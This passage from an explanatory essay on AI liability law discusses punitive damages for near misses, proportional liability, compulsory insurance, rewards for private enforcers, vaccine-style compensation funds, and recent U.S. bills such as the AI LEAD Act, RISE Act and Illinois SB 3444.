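Another Supreme Court decision, *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), may be a bigger obstacle to Weil's award. It held that a jury can't use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people who aren't part of the case, although the jury may consider the danger to others when deciding how badly the company behaved. Weil's award goes further by charging the developer for a risk to the whole world. A civil penalty for dangerous near misses, set by a legislature and paid by the developer to the state, would probably be safer.

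Someone would also have to estimate the 1-in-10,000 chance. If the true figure were 1 in a million, the right award would be $1 million, not $100 million. If experts disagreed by that much, the jury could choose almost any number.

Finally, a developer could prevent small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. It might, for example, stop its agents from damaging servers but ignore the risk that they will help someone make a weapon. An economic model by Chen et al. supports this concern. In it, charging more than the actual harm for ordinary accidents can make AI products safer overall, but it can't produce the right amount of research aimed at extreme risks. Regulation can do better there. Weil's damages would work best for small failures that have the same cause as a catastrophe.

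### Damages in proportion to probability

Proportional liability would help when victims can't show that an AI system more likely than not caused their loss. In the rare-loss version of the finance service, the flaw caused 100 of 300 identical thefts. Under the usual rule, the developer pays nothing. Under proportional liability, each of the 300 victims would receive a third of $300,000:

300 × $100,000 = $30 million

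The damages equal the harm the developer caused, so the developer has the right incentive to be careful. As in the polluted town, the drawback is that much of the money goes to people the developer didn't harm.

State courts could adopt this rule, or a legislature could require it. Plaintiffs in federal court might still lose on standing, which requires that the defendant "likely" caused the injury. Courts would also need a reliable estimate of how many thefts would have happened anyway, and the rule wouldn't help users who each lost too little to sue.

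### Would compulsory insurance help?

The law could require AI developers to buy insurance for accidents they couldn't pay for themselves. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) summarizes Weil's version of this proposal, in which the required coverage would rise with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities.

Insurance can make a company more careful if the insurer checks its precautions. In the first example, the $5 million safeguard cut the expected loss by $10 million. If courts charged developers for all the harm, an insurer could offer $10 million off the premium, and the developer would buy the safeguard. But if courts charge for only a tenth of the harm, the insurer saves $1 million and won't offer a discount big enough to cover the safeguard. Compulsory insurance therefore helps when companies can't pay damages, but not when harms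 never lead to a successful lawsuit.

Texas provides good evidence that requiring companies to buy a financial guarantee can work. Small oil and gas companies there could avoid the cost of environmental damage by going bankrupt, until the state imposed this requirement. The economist Judson Boomhower found that environmental outcomes among small companies improved substantially, and that most of the production they gave up moved to larger companies with better records.

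AI is harder to insure than an oil well. Insurers lack reliable data on AI incidents and fear extremely high costs, according to Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026). In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. Some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money instead of relying on insurance.

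However, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that brokers generally expected existing policies to cover most or all of the kinds of AI harm seen so far. The new exclusions could reduce that coverage as companies renew their policies.

An insurance exclusion affects large and small developers differently. A rich company without insurance pays the whole loss itself, which gives it a strong reason to be careful. A start-up without insurance may go bankrupt sooner and leave its victims with nothing. If a law required insurance that nobody would sell, it would effectively ban the activity.

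The nuclear industry's insurance system deals with part of this problem. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires the operator of a large reactor to buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, all the operators have to contribute, which makes about $16 billion available. Each company therefore has a reason to worry about the others' safety. A similar pool could make the largest AI developers watch one another. But the Act also caps the industry's liability, so victims or the government would still bear most of the cost of a $1 trillion disaster.

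### Paying people to sue

Rewarding private enforcers would make a violation more likely to lead to a case. Shavell points out that some harms are cheap to prevent but too expensive to sue over, so companies have no reason to prevent them. A share of a large penalty could make such cases worth bringing.

The reward for suing has to be big enough to make a case worth bringing. If someone could sue under SB 53 and keep 25 percent of the maximum $1 million penalty, she would get $250,000, which might not cover the cost of a hard case against OpenAI. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, where each of a million misleading statements could count as a separate violation, the same share might be worth hundreds of millions of dollars. A reward that large would attract good cases, but also trivial claims like those that led California's voters to restrict private suits in 2004.

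A legislature can avoid some of the standing problem by letting private people sue on the government's behalf, as Congress has done for fraud against the United States. A legislature that does this also needs to decide whether the attorney general can stop a weak case.

States have found another way to share the cost. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 used the same lawyers and filed complaints with long identical passages. One set of lawyers could therefore do much of the work for all eight cases.

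### Compensation funds

A fund can pay victims without a court deciding who harmed them. Since 1988 a federal program has compensated people injured by certain vaccines, using a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. If someone develops a listed injury within a set time after vaccination, the program generally presumes that the vaccine caused it.

A similar fund might suit AI voice fraud, where victims usually can't tell which company's model imitated a relative. Victims would only have to show that the fraud happened and probably involved an AI voice. Because a statute would create the fund, they wouldn't need to meet federal standing rules or form a class.

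But a flat tax per user has a similar weakness to market-share liability, since making a model safer wouldn't reduce what the company pays. The fund would encourage safety only if it charged more for riskier models, perhaps based on how often independent testers could misuse them. It would then work much like the corrective taxes that Shavell compares with liability. Such a tax is based on expected harm, so it can encourage safety even if the company couldn't pay for an actual disaster.

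### What legislators have proposed

Recent bills take opposite approaches to AI developers' liability. In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and let governments and injured people sue their developers in federal court. The bill would settle some of the arguments in *Garcia* and *Raine*, but it wouldn't help people who can't show a concrete injury.

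A Rhode Island bill from 2025 came closer to Weil's view. It would have made developers of advanced models strictly liable for some injuries to people who weren't using the model. California passed a narrower law that year, AB 316, which stops a company from defending itself by arguing that its AI acted autonomously. That helps a plaintiff who already has a case, but she still has to prove what caused her injury.

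Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, also from 2025, would protect developers from many lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their products. In return, developers would have to publish information about how their models work and where they fail. This is one answer to Ramakrishnan's concern that liability discourages disclosure. But if an AI tool missed a patient's tumor, the patient might be able to sue only the doctor or the hospital, even if the developer could have fixed the error more cheaply.

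An Illinois bill from 2026, SB 3444, would go further for the largest disasters. It would protect developers of frontier models from liability for incidents that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion in property damage, if they had published safety reports and hadn't caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. These developers could still owe damages for smaller incidents.
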